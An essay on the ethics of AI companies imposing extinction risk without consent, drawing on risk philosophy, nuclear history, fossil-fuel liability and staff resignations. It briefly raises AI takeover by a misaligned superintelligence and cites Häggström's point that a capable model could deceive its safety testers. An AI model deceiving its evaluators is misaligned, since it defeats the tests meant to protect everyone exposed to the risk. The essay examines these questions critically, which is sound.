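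Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She finds it suspicious that they raised it while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The public doesn't seem to have been distracted. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and Lichtenberg thinks this mood helped Coxon's posts to spread. Lennard's worry is more plausible for legislators, who can pass only a limited number of laws about AI in a year.

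A warning can be sincere and still be of little use. The best sign of sincerity is that the speaker gives something up, as Coxon did. Usefulness depends on whether listeners can act on the warning, and his critics have a point here. Fortune (2026) complained that his posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do next, and Axios, which took them seriously, called such warnings impossible to validate. A legislator can't act on Altman's remark in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Warnings would be more useful if speakers said which outcome they fear and by when, what evidence would change their minds, and what they want others to do. Amodei did some of this in a policy essay by attaching a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, which Anthropic promised to back with substantial money. Hubinger's admission is useful in a different way, because a regulator could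 respond by demanding the missing plan.

A few weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei responded to the complaint that he spreads gloom. In a post on 15 August, reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he said that his essays give equal space to AI's benefits but that social media clips leave them out. He agreed that the public's dislike of AI was a big problem, but he attributed it to an old distrust of companies and governments, which people suspect of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, and he acknowledged that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. He said that in the meantime he would be honest about the risks, because he believed that honesty is right in itself and does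 not harm credibility.

He is right about honesty, but distrust explains only some of the hostility. Someone who trusts Amodei completely will believe that he sees a 25% chance of things going really badly, and may want him to stop for that reason.

### What investors learn

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Before a company can sell shares to the US public, it must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes the risks to its business. Nolan noted that for AI companies these could include existential risks. In an amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a danger Amodei had stressed in September. The company said it was judging by its overall pace and by the models it expected to build, not by how its current models had performed.

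Anyone can read an S-1, but investors can do more with it than other people can. An investor who dislikes the risks can decline to buy, and one who buys on the strength of a misleading prospectus can sue. As with the surgeon's patient, the warning shifts responsibility, and someone who read about a danger and bought the shares anyway has little cause to complain about losing the money. But it shifts responsibility only for financial losses, because declining to buy the shares doesn't protect an investor if AI kills everyone.

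### Employees who share the estimate and stay

Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Marks wrote that people carry on because companies are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will win. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. But Coxon said in a later question-and-answer session on X that if the race is inevitable, you shouldn't take part in it. He added that Anthropic's leaders had largely started the race towards self-improving AI because they believed it was coming anyway. He had been at the company for only four months, so he may not be the best judge of how that race began.

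One employee among thousands bears a small part of the responsibility, and how small depends partly on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer, so Hubinger has a better reason to stay than Coxon had. That reason is weaker if safety research mainly reassures a company or its customers that the company can go ahead. Hubinger has said that Anthropic is not clearly on track, so it is fair to ask whether that is the main effect of his team's work.

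*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, raises the possibility that Coxon could have done more from within. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners, so he may have left while its safety practices could still be protected. But his resignation also prompted several colleagues to say publicly what they had apparently been saying in private, and their words carried weight because they still worked there.

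Employees can also object without leaving. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Speaking out alone is riskier. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, possibly for speaking out, though it cited a "breach of trust", an account they dispute. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the work will help kill everyone, and who stays to change the company, should be able to point to something they have changed.

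## When may anyone impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed?

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a stranger there will die, and no driver asks the residents first. If imposing a risk on people without their agreement always violated their rights, nobody could permissibly drive, which is implausible. But imposing a risk can be wrong even when no harm results, as when a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour and the gun doesn't fire. The claim that AI developers need authorization to impose catastrophic risk therefore requires an account of what distinguishes the driver from the man with the gun.

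The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson avoids both conclusions in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She imagines a landowner who throws a log onto a highway, where a man walking to work sees it in time. If people had a right against every risk of harm, the landowner would have infringed the walker's right, and also the right of someone in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights without that result. She also denies that the roulette player harms a victim who never finds out, but she thinks he acts wrongly because he imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible.

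Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the victim has a stronger complaint than that, because the game shows the usual signs that somebody has infringed a right. A bystander could use force to stop the roulette player, a court could punish him even if the gun didn't fire, and no amount of enjoyment could justify the game.

On either view, someone still has to say how high a risk is too high and what would justify imposing one. Two useful test cases are a 10% chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's figure for the next decade, and a one-in-a-million chance, a figure many sceptics could accept.

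### Counting expected deaths

The simplest method is to weigh expected deaths against expected benefits and choose the act with the highest expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance amounts to 800 million. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so to outweigh the 10% risk, AI would have to do something like prevent every death for 13 years. A single drug developed with AI could outweigh the smaller risk if it saved more than 8,000 lives.

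That verdict changes if people who aren't born yet count too. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which include people in other galaxies, are so large that even a 10^-30 chance would mean an expected loss of trillions. But crossing a street probably has more than a 10^-30 chance of setting off a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, and nobody thinks that makes it wrong. Decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes in this way. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but won't call the risk forbidden because of them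 alone.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of technology, has two further objections. Expected values are a good guide when the same kind of decision comes up many times. If seat belts cut the expected deaths on a region's roads from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people really will die each year. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that outcomes don't average out like this for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. The same is true of extinction by AI, which can happen only once.

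His other objection concerns fairness. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman would cause fewer expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to sacrifice him. This objection has less force against AI developers, because extinction would single nobody out and would kill the developers too.

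### A right with a threshold

Another approach gives people a right only against risks above a certain level. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered setting the level lower for graver harms, so that an act violates a person's rights once the probability of harm multiplied by its severity reaches a fixed value. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value could be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth a penny. Smith estimates that making toast carries about that chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so the rule would come close to forbidding people to make toast. Nozick concluded that nobody in his tradition had found a principled way to set the level.

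However low we set the probability below which imposing a risk of death is permissible, someone could play Russian roulette on another person at even lower odds. Smith imagines a man who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it, and pulls the trigger once at a sleeper's head. If each gun has six chambers, the chance of killing her is one in 600,000. What he does is still obviously wrong, and a bystander would still be justified in using force to stop him.

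The philosopher David McCarthy avoids thresholds by accepting that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but he adds that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This seems right when a man takes someone else's medicine to save his own life. But Smith replies that people risk starting a fire for reasons as trivial as wanting toast, and a right that yields to such reasons offers little protection. Smith proposes judging a risk by how normal the harm would be as well as by its probability. Roughly, the harm is more normal when a loaded revolver fires, as it was designed to, than when a toaster malfunctions and burns down a house.

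If engineers had good reason to expect an AI model to be safe, a takeover would mean that something had gone wrong. But Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If he is right, it would be unsurprising if training produced a superintelligence with aims nobody wanted, and the risk would resemble the revolver more than the toaster even if its probability were low.

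The 10% case needs no such refinement. Each person would face the same odds as the victim of Russian roulette played with a ten-chamber revolver, and any right against risk must cover that. If the risk were one in a million, a threshold based on each person's risk would probably allow development, but it isn't obvious that individual risk is what matters. In another of McCarthy's examples, a man dumps a toxic chemical in a river, and each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person gets such a dose is about 63%. The dumping is clearly wrong, even though no individual's risk is high.

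Extinction differs from the river case because either everyone dies or nobody does, and at a risk of one in a million, almost certainly nobody does. The river case therefore doesn't show that imposing the smaller extinction risk is wrong, but it does show that looking only at one person's odds can miss most of what an act does.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. On this view, a developer would have to justify the risk to each person separately, and could not outweigh one person's death by adding up small conveniences for billions of users.

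Contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's prospects before the outcome is known (the ex ante version) or what actually happens to them (the ex post version). Suppose a vaccine protects a million children from a serious disease but will kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Every child's parents have good reason to accept the injection beforehand, but afterwards one child has lost far more than any other child gained. An ex ante contractualist can easily allow the vaccine, while an ex post contractualist has trouble allowing it, or even air travel, since a plane will eventually crash and kill someone on the ground. Rüger still argues that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post version, partly because the ex ante version, as the philosopher Johann Frick develops it, gives a known person's life priority over the life of someone nobody can identify yet.

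From the ex ante point of view, a woman of 20 with 60 years left to live would need nearly seven extra years from AI, if all went well, just to offset a 10% risk of death and keep her life expectancy the same. She could also ask why the developers don't slow down and reduce the risk first. A man with terminal cancer could object to the delay, because he may not live to see the cure. But the developer has to justify the risk to her too, and his hope of a cure doesn't do that. A one-in-a-million risk would reduce her life expectancy by about half an hour, which a slightly better medicine would make up for.

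The ex post version gives odd results for the smaller risk. If an objection keeps its full strength however unlikely the harm is, then no one may do anything that has any chance of killing everyone, and crossing the street again becomes hard to justify. If the objection weakens with the probability, then a one-in-a-million chance of extinction may be easier to justify than a vaccine that is certain to kill one child. That seems backwards, since the extinction risk has an expected death toll 8,000 times as large. Contractualists developed the ex post view for cases where someone is sure to die, and it isn't a good guide to a risk that will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone.

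### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts with everyone's right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when it may be overridden. People put up with one another's risks because they gain from the whole arrangement. A stranger's driving does nothing for the pedestrians he passes, but they also drive, ride in cars or eat food that came by truck. A rule that each risk must benefit the person who bears it would therefore stop all traffic. It also isn't enough for total benefits to exceed total risks, because then some people could get rich by endangering others.

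His final rule is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. "Equitable" rules out a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than with no society at all. Nozick discusses a similar proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Nozick thinks this arrangement would still be unfair to some, such as children who die before they can do anything risky themselves.

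Frontier AI doesn't fit this exchange well. A driver in Stockholm may be a pedestrian tomorrow, but a farmer in Malawi will never be able to impose a risk of extinction on OpenAI's staff. A 10% risk of death is also far larger than the risks people ordinarily trade. A one-in-a-million risk is comparable to those, and Hansson's rule might allow it if the farmer got a fair share of the benefits. The developer would have to explain why it is acceptable to expose this farmer to the risk, and showing that the world benefits overall would not be enough.

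Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, collects features that make imposing a risk worse: the person exposed has no say, someone else gets the benefit, and the decision-maker gains from it. Frontier developers decide for people who have no say, and stand to gain far more than most of them. The developers share the danger, unlike the roulette player, which is some evidence that they take it seriously. But other people can still object to the risk, as they can to a drunk driver who also risks his own life.

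### The taxi driver and the veto

Häggström begins his paper with a passenger in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Altman, who was deciding whether to release GPT-5 (the paper is dated 6 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model the next day). Altman didn't know the probability of catastrophe, he would be risking 8 billion lives rather than four, and he hadn't asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks that all these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. His point about the stakes is slightly incomplete, because GPT-5 also offered far more than a saving of five minutes, as he acknowledges. But he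 is right that the failure to ask strengthens Altman's duty, since the driver asked everyone in the car and would have waited if any of them had refused.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that informed consent in medicine gives patients a veto over their treatment. This is workable because a treatment mainly affects the patient who receives it. Hansson writes that if everyone affected by a risk had a veto, one person could stop another from driving, the driver could stop the first from heating a house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Häggström takes up another of Hansson's arguments, that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent because people can't opt out. Medical consent also comes late in the process, after the doctor has drawn up a plan for the patient to accept or refuse, but people who live with the effects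 of a huge project may want a different project.

Häggström thinks that because nobody can get individual consent from 8 billion people, AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. He would look for it in elections where AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand the subject, and he says that none of this exists at present. He adds that the companies would need such consent even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because their plans would upend every part of the labour market.

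This standard may be too strict, since few technologies have ever been put to their own public vote. It is also unclear whether a majority could consent on behalf of everyone else. But public permission can clearly affect whether a risky act is wrong. Thomson thinks that if the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping debris, the landowner would have done no wrong by throwing his log there, even though the same man walked that way every day.

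Regulators commonly give this kind of permission, within limits. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, aircraft makers should show that any single type of failure that could destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' existing risk of sudden death in an accident, or roughly one in two million a year. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade averages about 1% a year, some 20,000 times the reactor limit, and it applies to everyone rather than just the people near one plant. A public body set such limits and the operator has to meet them, although they don't make the neighbours' consent unanimous.

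### The Faust parameter and how risks add up

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson chose 2%, reasoning that humanity faces plenty of other threats and AI might save it from some of them. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström says only that his own figure is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he estimates at a double-digit percentage.

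A Faust parameter is the risk a particular person would accept, and it varies from person to person. Someone who would accept a 2% risk and someone who would accept only one in a million are exposed to the same AI, so a developer who proceeds at 2% overrules the more cautious person. Aaronson's number shows what he would accept, but not that anyone else has agreed to it.

Aaronson meant the 2% to cover continued AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against using it as the limit for each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new Claude and Gemini. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass one half at the 35th release (1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51). To keep the total for 35 releases at 2%, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or one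 in 1,700.

The releases are probably not independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and could all be making the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the shared method is flawed and the first release kills everyone, and otherwise every release is safe. The total risk is then 2% however many models are released. In less extreme cases, where surviving one release is some evidence that the next is safe, the total risk for 35 releases lies between 2% and 51%.

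This would be more reassuring if the releases were all alike. If each new model is much more capable than the last, surviving the earlier ones is little evidence that the next one is safe, and its risk could be higher than 2%. The 51% figure follows whenever each release carries a 2% risk given that humanity has survived all the earlier ones, even if the risks are not independent.

Nozick described the general problem in 1974. Many people may each do something whose risk is too small to worry about, while the total risk is large enough to frighten everyone. Banning every such act would be excessive, since some of them could go ahead safely. Somebody has to decide which ones, and he admitted that a society without a central authority has nobody "capable of making, or entitled to make, these decisions". Frontier developers are in a similar position. Each might keep the risk from its own releases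 under 2% and still not control the total, so even a perfectly careful company couldn't keep humanity within Aaronson's limit by itself.

Any such limit also depends on who estimates the risk. Hansson gives the example of a man who carefully checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because with so much at stake, the chance that he made a mistake matters again. If a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 10%, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in a thousand, a thousand times the developer's estimate. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate before release that the risk is small, and that their present tests can't do this, partly because a sufficiently clever model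 could deceive its testers. Views that would allow a one-in-a-million risk are therefore of limited use to a developer that cannot show its risk is anywhere near that low.

### What extinction changes

A society can sometimes let people impose risks on others on condition that they pay for any harm. Nozick noticed that this is harder to arrange when the harm is death, because the victim can't collect, and he considered letting people sell their right to the payment while still alive. After extinction there would be no heirs or buyers of such rights to collect the payment, no company to pay it and no court to enforce it, so a promise to compensate people afterwards is worthless. Developers could still, in principle, pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk.

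If an AI system kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the accident or withdraw permission for the system, so the people who give permission have to be right the first time. Aviation, by contrast, became very safe partly because investigators study each crash and regulators change the rules. Regulators can also withdraw permission from an aircraft that turns out to be dangerous.

Future people are a harder case, because nobody can ask for their consent. Governments often make decisions that affect later generations, as when they bury nuclear waste, but those generations will exist and can dig the waste up. Extinction would mean that they never existed, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs them. Contractualists in particular have trouble naming the person to whom the developer owes a justification. Häggström thinks the longtermist argument (that the size of the future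 should weigh heavily in present decisions) has considerable merit, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour when people now alive are in danger themselves. The charge of illegitimacy doesn't depend on that argument either, since 8 billion living people could be asked for their consent and haven't been. But if future people do have a claim, then even a unanimous vote of everyone alive today would leave out most of the people with a stake in the decision.

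## What do nuclear weapons and fossil fuels show about global risks imposed without consent?

Governments and companies endangered the whole world without its consent before AI developers existed. Physicists tested an atomic bomb in 1945 after some of them had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Nuclear-armed states have threatened one another's cities for most of the time since, and oil companies went on selling fuel that their own scientists expected to warm the planet. A defender of the AI companies can say that humanity has lived with such risks before without demanding a vote, while a critic can reply that these were wrongs and that repeating them knowingly would be worse. To judge between them, it helps to know who made each decision, what they knew, and whether the people in danger ever accepted the risk.

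### The Trinity test

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion started this fusion, the heat released might spread the reaction through the air around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become the bomb project's scientific director, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the two men felt they had to carry on because German scientists might also be building a bomb, and that they would try to quantify the risk in the meantime.

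Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, made an early calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). The best-known version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, which compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy it would lose. In extremely hot air, electrons take energy from the nuclei and give it off as X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. If the losses are larger than the gains, the reaction dies out.

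The three men overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse very easily and always release the maximum energy. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

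The report ends less confidently, calling further work "highly desirable" because of the argument's complexity and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the measurements.

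This report was finished 13 months after the Trinity test, so nobody ignored its last sentence when setting off the bomb. Häggström, who likens the test to OpenAI's release of GPT-4, writes as though the physicists already had the report. His broader point is still partly right, because Wiescher and Langanke also think that, without measurements, physicists could not call ignition impossible in 1945. Bethe disagreed, writing in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". According to Time, though, he had told a Senate committee soon after the war only that it seemed "extremely unlikely". The atmosphere was never going to burn, but the scientists' responsibility depends on how sure they could reasonably be at the time.

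The most famous estimate of the risk is the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote in a magazine that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes both her account and Bethe's denial that any such probability had existed. Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who he said had never seen the calculations. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton described a stricter rule, without a number, that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. The number has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million.

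If Compton did set that limit, he was far more cautious than today's AI developers. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high as Compton's limit. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the chance that an advanced system will escape human control, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

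That would be an improvement, but what made the Trinity calculation convincing is hard to copy. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst about the quantities they hadn't measured and still get a reassuring answer, because they understood how hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable equation for what goals a superintelligence would pursue.

Good physicists with good equations also make mistakes. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb was expected to yield six megatons but yielded 15, according to a caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. Its designers had underestimated how one form of lithium in the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

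### Who decided about Trinity, and who paid

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists told America's civilian leaders about the ignition question. Hitler did hear about it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled in a memoir quoted by Inside Science that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star. Germany's surrender, more than two months before the test on 16 July 1945, had also removed the original reason for hurrying.

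Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and later a pioneer of risk analysis, argued that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use Starr to criticise AI companies, which they accuse of deciding for everyone how much danger is acceptable. They are sceptical of extinction risk and worry more about armed forces relying on faulty models. By Starr's standard, Compton shouldn't have set a limit for humanity, however strict. But Khlaaf and Myers West also say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, which may be true of power stations but wasn't true of the bomb.

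Fallout from Trinity did harm people. According to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025), about 30,000 people lived in the surrounding area, and many of them and their descendants developed rare cancers because of the test. A 2020 study by the National Cancer Institute gave a more cautious estimate of perhaps several hundred extra cancers. The army hadn't warned the residents, and afterwards told them an ammunition store had blown up.

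In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised to people who had lived downwind of later tests in Nevada and acknowledged that they had involuntarily borne an "increased risk of injury and disease" for the sake of national security. The act did not cover the people near Trinity until Congress extended it in July 2025. Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, treats the extension as acknowledging the damage from the test.

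People with a qualifying disease who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962 can now claim radiation compensation, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information* lists the payment as $100,000. Stone (2025) objects that the programme will expire again, leaving survivors unsure whether Congress will renew it. Lohmann reports that in July 2026 members of both parties announced that they would try to extend the programme to more communities.

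The act is useful to critics of AI developers because in it Congress acknowledged that the government had imposed added risk, as well as illness, on people without their agreement. But it pays only those who fell ill, and it came decades too late for anyone to refuse the risk.

### Threatening cities to keep the peace

Nuclear deterrence means threatening to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, in the hope of preventing one. Most people under threat have little influence over whether their government starts a war, and many live in countries that would take no part in one. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

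At least one leader put the odds of catastrophe higher than most AI executives do today. President John F. Kennedy, whom Americans had at least elected, told his aide Theodore Sorensen that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the chance that the Soviets would go all the way to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". He was estimating the risk of war, not human extinction, but his own decisions could help cause that catastrophe.

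The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to making everyone drive carefully over a holiday weekend by tying a baby to the front bumper of each car. This would save lives, but it would be a terrible thing to do to the babies. Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people under nuclear threat, unlike the babies, aren't tied to anything and go about their lives as usual. But a sleeping neighbour is also undisturbed while someone plays Russian roulette with his life, so this difference doesn't make the threat acceptable. Walzer himself considered the threat immoral, and accepted it for the time being only because leaving a country open to nuclear blackmail seemed worse.

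Other philosophers debated whether it is wrong even to intend nuclear retaliation. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez claimed in 1987 that a credible deterrent requires a real intention to kill innocent people if the threat fails, and that this intention is wrong even if nobody ever acts on it. They concluded that Western countries should give up their nuclear weapons even if this led to Soviet domination. Gregory Kavka had argued in 1978 that it can be right to form such an intention when doing so is the best way to prevent the attack that would lead one to act on it. Neither argument settles anything about AI developers, because they don't intend to kill anyone.

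In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and by 11 votes to 3 that none completely prohibits it. It held that using the weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these two conclusions, and the president's casting vote carried them. The Court also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

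The Court's opinion left open whether a state facing destruction may use nuclear weapons, which is the case that matters most because such a state is the most likely to use them. The Court also explained that a lack of authorisation doesn't make a weapon illegal, because states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. An AI developer could give the same answer to someone who called frontier development illegal. But the critics' charge is that it is illegitimate, and the absence of a law against it doesn't give a developer the standing to decide for others.

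### States that asked for a say

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best evidence that the exposed countries consented to nuclear weapons. More than 180 states without the bomb have joined it and promised not to build one. Five states that already had the bomb kept it and promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. So most of the world's governments did agree that a few states could stay armed, but on the understanding that this was temporary. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said unanimously that the duty to negotiate includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but all five states still have nuclear weapons.

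Many states without nuclear weapons grew impatient for disarmament. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to possess the weapons or threaten to use them. It took effect in 2021, but it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has. Its members have formally rejected the risk that these weapons impose on them, but the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

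The people of the Marshall Islands tried more direct methods. The United States governed the islands on behalf of the UN, and a few weeks after the Bravo test the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the testing. The tests continued until 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them.

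### What the oil companies knew

At a symposium in New York in November 1959, Teller also warned oil industry leaders about a danger to the atmosphere, and this one was real. He said that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the planet and that melting ice could eventually flood coastal cities. The historian Benjamin Franta drew attention to the speech in 2018.

Exxon's own scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that 63% to 83% of the warming projections those scientists made between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate. Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents acknowledged that people were causing global warming, while about 80% of its paid newspaper editorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil replies that its critics quote selectively and that its scientists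 published their research openly. Many of them did publish in journals, but newspaper editorials reach far more people than journal articles do.

AI executives have been more open about risk than Exxon was. Hubinger posted his estimate on X, whereas Exxon bought newspaper space to cast doubt on its own scientists' findings. Coxon's complaint that executives tone down their views for the press is closer to the Exxon case. Whether an oil company's customers accepted the risk depends partly on how open the company was about it. Someone who bought petrol in 1990 can hardly have consented to a danger that the seller was encouraging people to doubt.

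Fossil fuel companies' best defence is that almost everyone took part. Drivers burned the petrol, governments licensed the wells and taxed the product, and billions of people got heat, transport and food from it. This defence spreads responsibility among the people who used the fuel, so it is less persuasive to someone who used very little.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice has melted. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company that had never operated in Peru. He asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his property from a flood, about €17,000, because researchers had attributed that share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions to the company. In 2017 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm allowed the case to proceed to evidence, reasoning that even someone who acts lawfully can be liable for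 interfering with another person's property.

On 28 May 2025 the court rejected his claim. Experts had estimated a roughly 1% chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years, and the judges found this too low to count as a concrete threat. But they accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to help pay to prevent such damage, in proportion to its share of emissions. They also held that the distance between Germany and Peru was no reason to reject a claim.

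Both parts of the ruling bear on AI. The judges were willing to consider a company's duty to a stranger on another continent before any harm had happened, but they required proof that the harm was fairly likely. Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years is far above the 1% that the court found too low in Lliuya's case, while a sceptic's estimate of one in a million is far below it. Either estimate would be harder to prove than the flood risk, because experts could study the slopes above the lake but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. The court was considering the danger to one house, so it had no reason to ask whether a 1% risk would still be tolerable if it threatened everyone alive.

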